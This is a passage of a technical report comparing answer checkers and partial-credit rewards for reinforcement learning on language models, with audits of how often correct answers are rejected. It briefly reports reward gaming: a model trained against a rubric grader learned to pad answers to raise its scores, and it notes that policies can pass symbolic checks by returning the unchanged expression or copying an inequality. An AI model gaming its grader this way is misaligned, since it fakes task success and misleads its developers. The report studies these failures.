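Google Cloud can also parse the extracted text as JSON, look up a named key and apply one of the string operations to its value. This separates the answer from the explanation without a search for tags. But it searches only the top-level keys, so with the key `answer` it would miss the value in `{"result": {"answer": "1/2"}}`. JSON syntax causes further false negatives. `{"answer": 1/2}` is invalid because JSON allows fractions only inside quotation marks. `{"answer": "\frac{1}{2}"}` is valid but gives the wrong string, because JSON reads `\f` as a form feed character. The policy has to write `\\frac` instead.

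A checker can also compare whole JSON structures. NVIDIA does this for grid puzzles by converting the policy's text into nested lists of integers and testing whether they equal the reference, which makes spacing irrelevant. (Python counts the value `true` as the integer 1, so the published example would also accept a grid with `true` in place of a 1.)

Customers must write code to compare answers numerically or symbolically, which both OpenAI and Google support. OpenAI's environment for running this code includes the algebra library SymPy and has no network access. If the code raises an error, the grade is 0, so an answer that the code fails to parse gets the same grade as a wrong answer.

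New projects can't rely on OpenAI's graders because the company is deprecating them, along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows that use them, according to a notice in its guide. Microsoft's documentation lists reinforcement fine-tuning as generally available for o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5.

### Numbers within a tolerance

A numeric comparison converts both strings to numbers and accepts a small difference. NVIDIA's example first checks whether the normalised strings are identical. If they differ, it converts both with Python's `float()` and accepts the answer if the difference is at most one millionth, or one millionth of the larger number, whichever is greater.

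This matches "0.50" with "0.5", but `float()` can't parse "1/2". If the reference is "1/2", the conversion fails and the checker rejects "0.5" without comparing the values. Python's `Fraction` type parses both forms, as well as "2/4", and using it gives the next row of the opening table. `Fraction` still fails on LaTeX and on the full stop in "1/2.".

The tolerance can also cause the check to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. NVIDIA's example rejects 0.333 when the reference is 0.333333333, because the difference is far more than a millionth, but accepts 0 when the reference is a probability of 0.0000001. A tolerance proportional to the reference accepts an answer that is off by one if the reference is a large enough integer. NVIDIA therefore recommends choosing the tolerance based on the task's units and expected precision.

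Some graders also allow for percentages. One hosted by the Hugging Face user hjkim00 has an option to accept the reference divided or multiplied by 100, as well as the reference itself. This correctly matches 50 with 0.5 when one of them is a percentage, but in Natalia's problem it would also accept 0.72 and 7,200.

### How Math-Verify parses and compares

Symbolic equivalence checking compares answers as mathematical expressions rather than as strings or single numbers. It can recognise that x(x + 1) equals x² + x, whereas a list of text replacements could not establish such equalities in general. A common choice is Math-Verify, an open-source library by the AI company Hugging Face. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify*, describes three stages.

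To extract the answer, the library tries a series of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the library starts with the last match. It keeps the first candidate that it can convert into an expression.

The parser first removes units from the candidate, repairs malformed commands and reduces "x = 1" to 1. It then uses a LaTeX grammar to convert the result into a SymPy object. In this form, `\frac{2}{4}` is a ratio of two integers, and "10%" is 0.1.

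The library first checks whether the two expressions have the same string or the same structure. For numeric expressions, it then checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. It compares sets and matrices element by element, and treats a < 2 and 2 > a as equivalent.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists pairs of answers that the leaderboard's previous grader wrongly rejected and Math-Verify accepts. They include 1/3 and 0.333333, "k = 1" and 1, and {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4}. Although the previous grader used the algebra library SymPy, it failed to parse some answers and lacked rules for comparing others.

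Math-Verify still rejects some equivalent answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that it struggled with disjoint ranges and with problems that have several valid tuples. Math-Verify's documentation lists dots among the formatting details it fixes, but Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that two configurations of the library accepted `\frac{1}{2}` and rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The opening table therefore has no single verdict for "1/2." under symbolic equivalence. Xin tested version 0.9.0, which PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* dates to January 2026.

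The library also finds LaTeX only inside a mathematical environment, such as dollar signs or a box. If a checker extracts the contents of a box and passes on a bare `\frac{1}{2}`, the library may find nothing to parse. NVIDIA's example puts the stored reference back into a box before calling the library.

Its false positives come partly from the tolerance that makes it useful. Since it removes units, 10 cm and 10 km can both become 10. If a plain-text answer reads "1/2 or 1/3", the rule of starting with the last match selects 1/3, so the policy passes if the reference is 1/3 but fails if it is 1/2. Checking symbolic equality can also pass a policy that hasn't done the task. If the task is to expand x(x + 1), the policy can return the expression unchanged, because it is equal to the correct answer.

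Some graders add restrictions for this reason. cobi-inc's *math grader* uses SymPy but rejects fractions that aren't in lowest terms, such as "2/4", and decimal equivalents of integers. If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the policy answers 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify rejects the answer by default, because the policy may have copied the inequality from the question. It accepts the interval as an answer when the reference is the inequality.

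The order of the inputs therefore matters, and the documentation puts the reference first. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* puts the policy's answer first. Under the documented rules, reversing the order means that when the reference is an inequality, a copy of it is accepted and an interval is rejected. The same code switches to a short string normaliser if Math-Verify isn't installed or raises an error, so two developers running identical training code could use different comparisons without noticing.

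The documentation on Ecosyste.ms recommends stricter settings for training than for evaluation. It recommends turning off the repair of malformed commands and the handling of equations, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX to earn the reward. Symbolic simplification can take a very long time on some expressions, so NVIDIA advises running it with a time limit. It also advises recording parser failures separately from wrong answers.

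### Combining comparisons

Because different comparisons miss different answers, many checkers use more than one. *Omni-R1* (2026) compares numerically if both strings are numbers, symbolically if the answer contains mathematical expressions, and otherwise by a conservative text match. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for research on code generation, runs two checkers and accepts an answer if either does. One is Math-Verify. The other generates a growing set of equivalent forms for the answer and another for the reference, and looks for a form that appears in both.

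Accepting an answer when either checker accepts it can only reduce false negatives, but it keeps the false positives of both. In the opening table, the DeepSeek-Math-style normaliser accepts "1/2." and `\frac{1}{2}`, while the comparison that reads decimals and fractions accepts "0.5" and "2/4". Together they accept every string equal to one half and reject the other two. They would still accept "1 1/2" for a reference of 11/2, because the normaliser does.

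Hosted services differ in how they support this rule. A formula in OpenAI's combined grader can take the maximum of several string checks, so one match is enough for full reward. Google Cloud combines separate rewards as a weighted average. If a customer sets up one exact match for "1/2" and another for "0.5", with equal weights and a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, an answer in either form receives a reward of only 0.5. A single search pattern that lists both forms, `^(1/2|0\.5)$`, would give either answer the full reward.

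## Tasks that suit exact matching, and when partial credit helps

Exact matching works best when a question has one correct answer that is hard to guess and can be written in only a few ways. The policy also has to sometimes answer correctly before training begins. Many tasks meet only some of these conditions. For example, a multiple-choice letter is easy to guess, and a diagnosis may have several names.

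OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning suggests checking that a task has one correct answer by having experts do it independently, with only the instructions and information that the model gets. If they disagree, the task is probably too ambiguous and needs reframing.

OpenAI also advises customers to evaluate the model before training it, because a model that scores 0% or the maximum can't improve this way. The prompt affects whether the model succeeds early in training, as Hou's experiment with worked examples showed.

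OpenAI objects to guessable tasks because rewarding a lucky answer also rewards the faulty reasoning that came before it. It suggests dividing broad classes into subclasses and turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

### Six kinds of task

The table leaves out early success, since that varies with the policy.

| Task | One correct answer | Few ways to write it | Hard to guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
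| Mathematics with integer answers | yes | yes | usually |
| Multiple choice | yes, if the question is sound | yes | no |
| Classification | if experts agree on the labels | yes | no, with few labels |
| Field extraction | often, but the edges of a phrase are debatable | yes, if the policy copies the text | usually |
| Short factual answers | usually | no, because names and dates vary | usually |
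| Medical phrases | often | no | usually |

Integer problems like Natalia's come closest to the ideal, although the answers to some, such as "How many real roots does this equation have?", are still easy to guess. They also make up only part of mathematics. Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single number as the answer, compared with 45.4% of their college questions from many subjects.

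Those college questions began as multiple choice. Su and colleagues deleted the wrong options and kept the text of the right one as the reference answer, which is the kind of conversion OpenAI recommends. This makes guessing harder, but the answer no longer has a fixed spelling. If the correct option was "C. the pancreas", a checker that once compared single letters now has to handle "pancreas" and "the beta cells of the pancreas".

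Classification labels have a fixed spelling, which suits exact matching. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a string check compares the label with the reference. A second model grades the written explanation, and each score counts for half of the reward. A random guess among three labels is right a third of the time, and the boundary between labels can be unclear. One training question asks whether the company has had an outside security audit in the past year. The policy document doesn't mention one, and the reference is "needs review", but a careful expert might have chosen "no".

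In field extraction, the policy copies pieces of a document into named fields. Exact matching suits an invoice number. A place is harder, because "northern market" and "the northern market in the old town" may both be fair readings of the same sentence. The developer also has to decide whether to match the whole record or each field separately. If the policy gets five of six fields right, an exact match on the whole record returns 0, while averaging the matches for each field returns 5/6.

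Short factual answers vary more. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" refer to the same man, so many question-answering datasets store a list of accepted answers. For medical phrases, such a list would have to be long. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "gouty arthritis" when the reference is "gout". A human might give this at least partial credit, but an exact match returns 0.

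### How DAPO turned answers into integers

A developer can also change the questions to suit the checker. *DAPO* (2025) took mathematics problems from websites and official competition pages, where the answers include expressions and formulas as well as numbers. To avoid writing parsing rules for all of these, the researchers selected problems and rewrote them so that every answer was an integer, as in the American competition AIME. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 prompts.

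If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. For example, (3 + √5)/2 becomes 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. The new question has to specify the form of the original answer, because (6 + √20)/4 is the same number but gives 30. A policy that wrongly arrives at (1 + √7)/2 also gets 10 and earns the full reward. A policy that solves the original problem but makes a mistake in the addition earns nothing.

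Requiring integer answers excludes proofs, explanations and problems that ask for any one of many valid constructions. A problem whose answer is an interval or a function qualifies only if there is a sensible way to convert that answer to an integer. The policy then gets no practice giving the original expression as its final answer, which may matter if users want that expression.

### Results on mathematics

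The early evidence for matching rewards comes from mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH when its developers applied RLVR after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, had no supervised fine-tuning first, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning, according to the first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

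Researchers still train on final answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 86.2% on GSM8K and from 61.2% to 68.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. The policy already solved most of these test problems before training, so it easily met the condition of early success.

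These before-and-after figures show that answer checking can make a model better at mathematics. They don't isolate the effect of the comparison rule, because the model, the data and the amount of training also affect the gain.

### What word overlap measures

Partial credit gives a wrong or differently worded answer a reward between 0 and 1. A common version is *word-overlap F1*. Precision here is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). (These measure words within one answer, unlike a checker's precision and recall.)

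*Fuzzy matching* also compares characters. OpenAI's medical example combined a fuzzy score (weight 0.85) with an exact match (weight 0.15). The fuzzy score ignores word order and gives full marks if one phrase contains every word of the other.

The table compares this combined grader with word-overlap F1, using the SQuAD-style normalisation described earlier. Exact matching would score every row 0. OpenAI published the combined scores for the ileus, virus and pituitary answers, and the other values follow from the formulas.

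| Reference | Answer | Same meaning? | Word-overlap F1 | Combined fuzzy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gout | gouty arthritis | at least partly | 0 | 0.36 |
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | yes | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | nearly | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| beta-thalassemia major | beta-thalassemia minor | no | 0.50 | 0.77 |
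| pituitary adenoma | hypopituitarism | no | 0 | 0.48 |

Both scores sometimes rank a worse answer above a better one. Beta-thalassemia major leaves patients dependent on transfusions, while the minor form is largely benign, yet an answer that confuses the two scores higher on both measures than "gouty arthritis" does for the reference "gout". Under GRPO, this kind of error does harm when both answers are in the same group. For example, if the reference is "gout", the fuzzy grader would score "gout or lupus" at 0.85, far above "gouty arthritis".

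OpenAI tested this grader on its o4-mini model with 100 training cases. In one run before training, 16 answers matched exactly, and the average combined score was about 0.57. The reward stagnated during training, which OpenAI attributes to a signal that wasn't rich enough. OpenAI didn't do a run with exact matching alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fuzzy part helped or hurt.

OpenAI next replaced the string grader with a language model that followed a scoring rubric. The model being trained learned to pad its answers. When the reference was "aspirin", for example, it gave a dose and added a second drug. Padding raised scores by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without improving predictions. After OpenAI tightened the rubric, the trained model averaged 0.72 on 100 test cases, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. The same rubric supplied the training reward, so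 part of this gain may come from fitting the grader.

Su and colleagues compared two string rewards. One was 1 if the response contained the reference and 0 otherwise. The other was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that the response and reference share divided by the number that occur in either. If the reference is "72" and the response is "Natalia sold 72 clips", the first reward is 1 but the Jaccard similarity is 1/4.

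Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and the partial-credit reward did worse with all of them, by 10 to 16 points in mathematics and 4 to 10 points on the multi-subject questions. With one algorithm, training on the partial-credit reward lowered the model's mathematics score from 43.4% to 41.7%. They suggest that extra words lowered the reward for correct answers. The reference answers in mathematics averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, and often included explanations, so a correct response could share few words with them.

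### Exact match against F1 in a small search agent

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for partial credit in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require two to four linked facts. The model could search, read five passages, and search again until it gave an answer or reached a limit of 10 turns or 8,192 tokens.

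The researchers used GRPO with groups of five and changed only the reward:

- *Exact match* gave 1 if the normalised answer equalled an accepted answer and 0 otherwise.
- *F1* gave the best word-overlap score against any accepted answer.
- *F1 with a floor* did the same, but gave 0.1 to a well-formed response whose answer had no words in common with any accepted one.

They ran each reward with three random seeds, which set the order of the data and the sampling of responses. They tested checkpoints (saved versions of each model) on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. Because the runs differed in length, the main comparison uses the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of each. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over the benchmarks, which was 0.092 before training.

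| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed. It also gave the lowest mean word-overlap F1 (0.340, against 0.393 for training on F1 and 0.389 for training on F1 with a floor) and the lowest score on a more lenient test that accepted any answer containing the reference. Still, all nine runs improved greatly on the untrained model, so exact match worked as a reward, but less well than the other two.

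Jayadas and colleagues propose that exact matches were so rare that most groups received five zeros and had no gradient. Suppose the reference is "University of Paris" and the five responses are "University of Warsaw", "Paris", "Sorbonne" and two that never reach an answer. Exact match gives all five 0. F1 gives 0.67 to the first, 0.5 to the second and 0 to the rest, so GRPO has a gradient. The advantages would be +1.49 for "University of Warsaw", +0.92 for "Paris" and −0.80 for each of the others. The update would discourage the unfinished responses, but also favour "University of Warsaw" over "Paris" and discourage "Sorbonne", a familiar name for the University of Paris.

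The study doesn't prove this explanation, because the researchers didn't record how much rewards varied within groups. The exact-match runs did have the smallest gradients with every seed, which is consistent with the explanation. Larger groups might have solved the problem without partial credit, since they are less likely to contain only zero rewards.

The models trained on exact match seem to have been worse at finishing their responses rather than at answering correctly. On the four benchmarks that require linked facts, 22.8% of their responses ended without a usable answer, against 12.7% for models trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained on F1 with a floor. Among completed responses that used two searches, the exact-match models were right slightly more often than the others, but this comparison is only suggestive because the completed responses may have been to easier questions. Exact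 match gives a wrong answer no more reward than a response that runs out of tokens, whereas F1 often gives some reward for an attempt.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. If the reward made no difference, the chance that exact match would come last with all three seeds is 1/27, or about 0.037, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 1/9. Each figure in the table also comes from the best of many checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the same questions they report results on. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match with seed 44 is clearly larger than the error this could introduce. That seed's exact-match run recovered to 0.318 by step 310 and overtook F1 with a floor, so exact match may just learn more slowly.

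The experiment also covers only one model and one training dataset. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more that got the opposite result. In that study, plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving final answers, and F1 did better only after the researchers added a penalty. They also cite an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which F1 did better. Model size therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, and nobody has shown how to predict when a policy will stop answering.

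Comparing these runs by their training rewards can mislead a developer because the rewards are on different scales. With seed 44, F1 with a floor, which rewards even wrong answers if they are well formed, reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%.

### Partial credit for extracted fields

Partial credit suits field extraction better, because each field can be scored separately and a record with most of its fields right is more useful than an empty one. In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find events in text, identify their types and extract phrases describing details such as who took part. Their basic reward combined an average of six F1 scores with a check that the output could be parsed. The model trained with this reward achieved an average F1 of 27.36 on seven test datasets.

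They then added four rewards. Three favoured phrases copied from the source, complete coverage and accurate phrase boundaries, and the fourth discouraged extra events. Each reward raised the average when added alone, and all four together raised it to 30.79. Discouraging extra events reduced invented details but increased omissions, so a developer still has to decide which error is worse.

All these runs also made responses within a group more varied by giving each response a prompt with a different set of irrelevant event types. Without this method, the average was 23.56 with the basic reward and 22.54 with the full set of rewards. In this experiment, then, finer partial credit helped only when the responses within a group were varied enough. Adjali and colleagues didn't test a reward based only on exact matches.

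### BLEU as a reward for open-ended writing

Exact matching doesn't work for a letter or a piece of advice, but string overlap can still produce a reward. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of a response's sequences of one to four words also occur in one or more references, and penalises responses that are too short. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. With five references written by language models, it agreed 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer response agreed 65.1% of the time, and a learned reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

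The references had to be good. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than with the rule that picks the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can share few word sequences.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using GRPO with either BLEU or an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also trained a version with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks on which another language model judged the responses.

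| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | BLEU reward | Learned reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model and was up to 48 times faster to compute. In a comparison of 120 pairs of responses, one annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's response better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, but they didn't know which model had written which response.

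Jiang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested BLEU on other data. Averaged over five open-ended benchmarks, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 23.8 with BLEU, 26.7 with supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts and 28.8 with a learned reward model. The three methods ranked in the same order on the 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues had found that BLEU worked best on prompts where the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest, so they selected those, whereas Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random.

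Jiang and colleagues' own method also matches strings, but only those that carry the content. Before training, a language model picks out the main points of each reference and a few keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. During training, a program scores how many of those keywords appear in the response in the same order as in the reference, then averages this score with checks of length and formatting. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 with this reward, higher than with BLEU or the learned reward model. Not counting the preparation of the references, computing the reward added only 0.71% overhead compared with a run with random rewards.

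## How often correct answers are rejected

Researchers have measured false negatives in two ways, and the published rates run from about 5% to 65%. One way is to rewrite reference answers without changing their meaning and see whether the checker still accepts them. Every rejection is then an error, but the rewritten answers may not resemble what a policy writes. The other way is to collect responses from real models and have a person or a language model decide which are correct. These answers are realistic, but the accuracy of the measured error rate depends on the accuracy of those decisions.

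### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin's audit of September 2026 started from 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin made up the other 2,000, because sets and intervals account for only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets. A program then applied 43 kinds of change, such as converting a fraction to a decimal, adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36. Four checkers compared the originals with the rewritten versions, for a total of 307,420 verdicts. (That total includes answers that Xin deliberately made wrong.)

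The table covers only changes that keep the meaning and that the checker's design covers.

| Checker | Rewritten answers | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math-style string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
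| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The number of answers varies by checker because Xin doesn't count rejections of forms that a checker has no rules for, such as a boxed answer given to a normaliser without an extraction step. This makes sense for finding bugs, but a policy loses the reward even when the rejection isn't counted. The string normaliser rejected all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions, none of which Xin counted. Including them would put its acceptance rate at about 87%, roughly equal to that of the three-step checker in the second row. When Xin left out the made-up answers, the rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-step checker's rate was slightly higher than the normaliser's.

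The last column counts cases where the checker crashed, couldn't parse the answer or ran past a five-second limit. Xin counts these separately from rejections because they need a different fix. The three-step checker accepted every rewritten answer it could judge, so reducing its false negatives means fixing its parser rather than its comparison rules, although its numeric tolerance also lets in some wrong answers. Counting crashes as rejections would also make a checker look better than it is on wrong answers. A checker that crashed on every answer that was a set would seem to have a false-positive rate of zero for sets without having compared any.

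The two Math-Verify rows come from the same library with different extraction settings, yet the settings disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. Nearly half of the disagreements were among the 8,313 pairs in forms that the plain setting doesn't cover, such as sets and certain LaTeX fractions. On the other 22,953 pairs, Xin's counts imply that the settings disagreed about 36% of the time. Two projects could therefore both truthfully report using Math-Verify but score many answers differently. Xin recommends that papers state the checker's version, extraction setting and runtime along with its name.

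According to Xin, the best-known figure before this audit came from Hugging Face's evaluation guidance, which said that one program accepted about 94% of its own reference answers and attributed the rejections to problems parsing LaTeX. Xin instead found that, with Math-Verify's default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from changes to whitespace and punctuation, such as a single line break after `\frac{1}{2}`.

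However, the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of test cases. About half of the rewritten answers (15,704 of 31,266) differed from the original in whitespace or punctuation. The default setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets made up only 3.8% of the failures because there were so few of them. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain these variants in equal proportions, so a developer whose problems mostly have sets as answers would see a different main cause of failures.

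The string normaliser had different weaknesses. It rejected only 4.4% of the answers with changed whitespace or punctuation, but 25.4% of those that switched between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of those with rewritten square roots.

### Responses from real models

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets to measure errors on realistic answers. They collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each answer agreed with the reference. They also tested a general science dataset that includes physics and finance.

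The table shows the recall of three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The denominator is the number of responses that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
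| *Average for mathematics* | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision, the fraction of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 0.99 on every mathematical dataset. The lowest value on any dataset was 0.98, for Math-Verify on general science. An answer that passes one of these checkers is therefore almost always correct, at least when the policy hasn't been trained against that checker.

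The verl checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX. Its recall in mathematics is 6 to 7 points lower on average, which gives a rough idea of how much recall is lost by comparing strings alone. Parsing doesn't catch every equivalent answer, though. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the rule-based checker rejected 45° when the reference angle was π/4. In another, it rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was the equivalent C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from *n*.

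Recall also fell as the models got stronger. With Math-Verify, it averaged 0.92 for the two models that reason at length and was higher for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that weak models mostly solve easy problems with simple answers, while strong models also solve problems whose answers are harder to match. Strong models could also be writing their answers less conventionally. Comparing recall only on problems that every model solved would help to separate the two explanations. In either case, a developer who measures recall on the policy before training may overestimate recall later in training.

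Gupta and Joshi report a third measurement, which they attribute to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. The cited paper defines the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, so 10.4% corresponds to a recall of about 0.90. This is slightly below the 0.92 to 0.95 that Huang and colleagues found on MATH, possibly because the rule-based checker in the cited paper's experiments only tests whether numbers and fractions are equal, so it would miss equivalent algebraic expressions.

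### The 38% figure

The most widely quoted figure, 38.5%, looks much worse. It comes from *TinyV*, in which Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in a version of Big-Math. About 226,000 responses had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models both classified 87,000 of these (38.5%) as correct.

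This figure is a share of rejected responses, so it depends on how often the policy is wrong as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The table shows the results when it scores 1,000 responses from policies of different strengths.

| Correct responses | Correct but rejected | All rejected | Correct share of the rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
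| 200 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 550 | 9.1% |
| 860 | 86 | 226 | 38.1% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. The last column rises because a stronger policy gives fewer wrong answers, so correct answers make up a larger share of those the checker rejects.

The bottom row is close to what Xu and colleagues found. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems makes about a million, of which Prime Verifier rejected 226,000. If it correctly accepted almost all the others, it rejected about 10% of the correct responses, in line with the other measurements. (The rate would be higher if many responses had no box and dropped out of the count, because there would then be fewer accepted ones.)

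Papers often misstate or overlook this denominator. Even the abstract of *TinyV* applies the 38% to model-generated responses in general. Xin mentions reported false-negative rates "near 38%" and describes the rewriting audit as a lower bound on them. But a share of rejected responses can't be compared in this way with a share of rewritten correct answers, and the plain Math-Verify setting rejected 46.2% of the rewritten answers, which is more than 38%.

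Xu and colleagues also report wrong rejections as a share of all responses, a different denominator from those above. When they trained models on 5,000 difficult problems, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average. The rate is probably due partly to how they chose the problems. They selected ones where the checker had accepted only one of four earlier responses, and a problem can look difficult by that measure because the checker tends to reject its correct answers.

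False negatives also cluster on particular problems. The 226,000 rejected responses came from 95,000 problems, and 40,000 of those problems had at least one wrongly rejected response. On these 40,000 problems, an average of about 2.2 of the four responses were wrongly rejected. A recall of 0.90 means that the checker rejects one in ten correct responses overall, but the rate varies by problem. For some problems, it may reject nearly every correct response because the reference answer is written in a form that the policy rarely uses.

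A language model then sorted the affected problems by cause. The most common cause was a difference in wording, such as a reference of "Any odd number of participants" and an answer of "odd". Formatting came second, for example `f(x) = 2 x` against `f(x)=2x`. Notation came third, such as a reference written as an interval and an answer written as an inequality. Some sources were much worse than others. In cn_k12, a collection of school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

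This ranking differs from Xin's, where whitespace and punctuation came first. The two audits used different checkers and different test cases. Xin varied whitespace or punctuation in half of the rewritten answers and didn't paraphrase answers written in words, so wording couldn't have come first in that audit.

### Who decided that an answer was correct

Xin's method doesn't need a judge, because the change guarantees that the two answers are equal. But if a checker rejected 12/36, the audit would count that as an error even if the question asked for lowest terms.

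When an audit uses real responses, someone has to judge whether each answer is correct. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and told it that it didn't need to solve the problem. Their recall figures therefore measure agreement with the reference. If the reference is wrong and the policy is right, the judge should mark the policy's answer as wrong, and the audit won't count a false negative. The judges in *TinyV*, however, noticed three questions with wrong references. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad training labels and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

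To test GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues had two people judge 1,000 responses, 200 from each dataset. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.93 overall and lowest, at 0.91, for Skywork-OR1 and general science, the two datasets where the checkers also did worst.

Agreement this high is enough to show that a recall of 0.78 is worse than one of 0.95, but not that a precision of 0.99 is worse than a perfect one. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of the answers a perfect checker accepted, the checker's precision would appear to be 0.99.

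Judging errors also affect some measures more than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the checker accepts 720 of them and nothing else. Its recall is 0.90, and 80 of the 280 rejected responses, or 28.6%, are correct. If the judge marks 10 of the 200 wrong answers as correct, measured recall falls only to 0.89, but the measured share of rejected responses that are correct rises to 32.1%. An audit like the one in *TinyV* therefore needs a more accurate judge.

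Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both language models labeled it correct. They checked 200 of those responses by hand and found one mistake, which is good evidence that the 87,000 doesn't include many wrong answers. But the sample contained only responses that both models had passed, so it couldn't reveal correct responses that one of them had wrongly rejected. By the models' own standard of correctness, 38.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

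That standard is disputable, though. The paper's list of false negatives includes an answer of 85.71 where the reference is 600/7, and one of 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%. Whether these answers are correct depends on how much precision the question required. If the people and models judging them were equally lenient about rounding, they would agree with each other but count more false negatives than a strict examiner would.

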